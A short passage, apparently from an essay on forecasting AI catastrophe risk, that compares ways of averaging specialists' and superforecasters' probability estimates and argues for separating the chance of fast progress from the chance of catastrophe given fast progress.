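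For catastrophe, the limit of 1.4 to 1 assumes that about a quarter of the evidence from the benchmark tests carries over, measured on a logarithmic scale. That fraction is a guess, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. With equal weights, the average of the AI specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 1.7%. Weighting the specialists 1.4 to 1 raises it to 1.9%, and if all the evidence carried over, it would be 2.4%. The method of averaging matters about as much. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, as Rosenberg and colleagues do when they combine two people's probabilities, gives 1.1% with equal weights.

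A long-run risk forecast is therefore more useful when split into two parts. The first is the probability of fast progress, which readers can estimate from the benchmark record and should raise if AI keeps beating expectations. The second is the probability of catastrophe if progress is fast. That estimate should depend mainly on evidence about whether developers can control their models and whether safeguards work. Forecasters' track records should count for little in the second estimate until some of them have a record on those questions.
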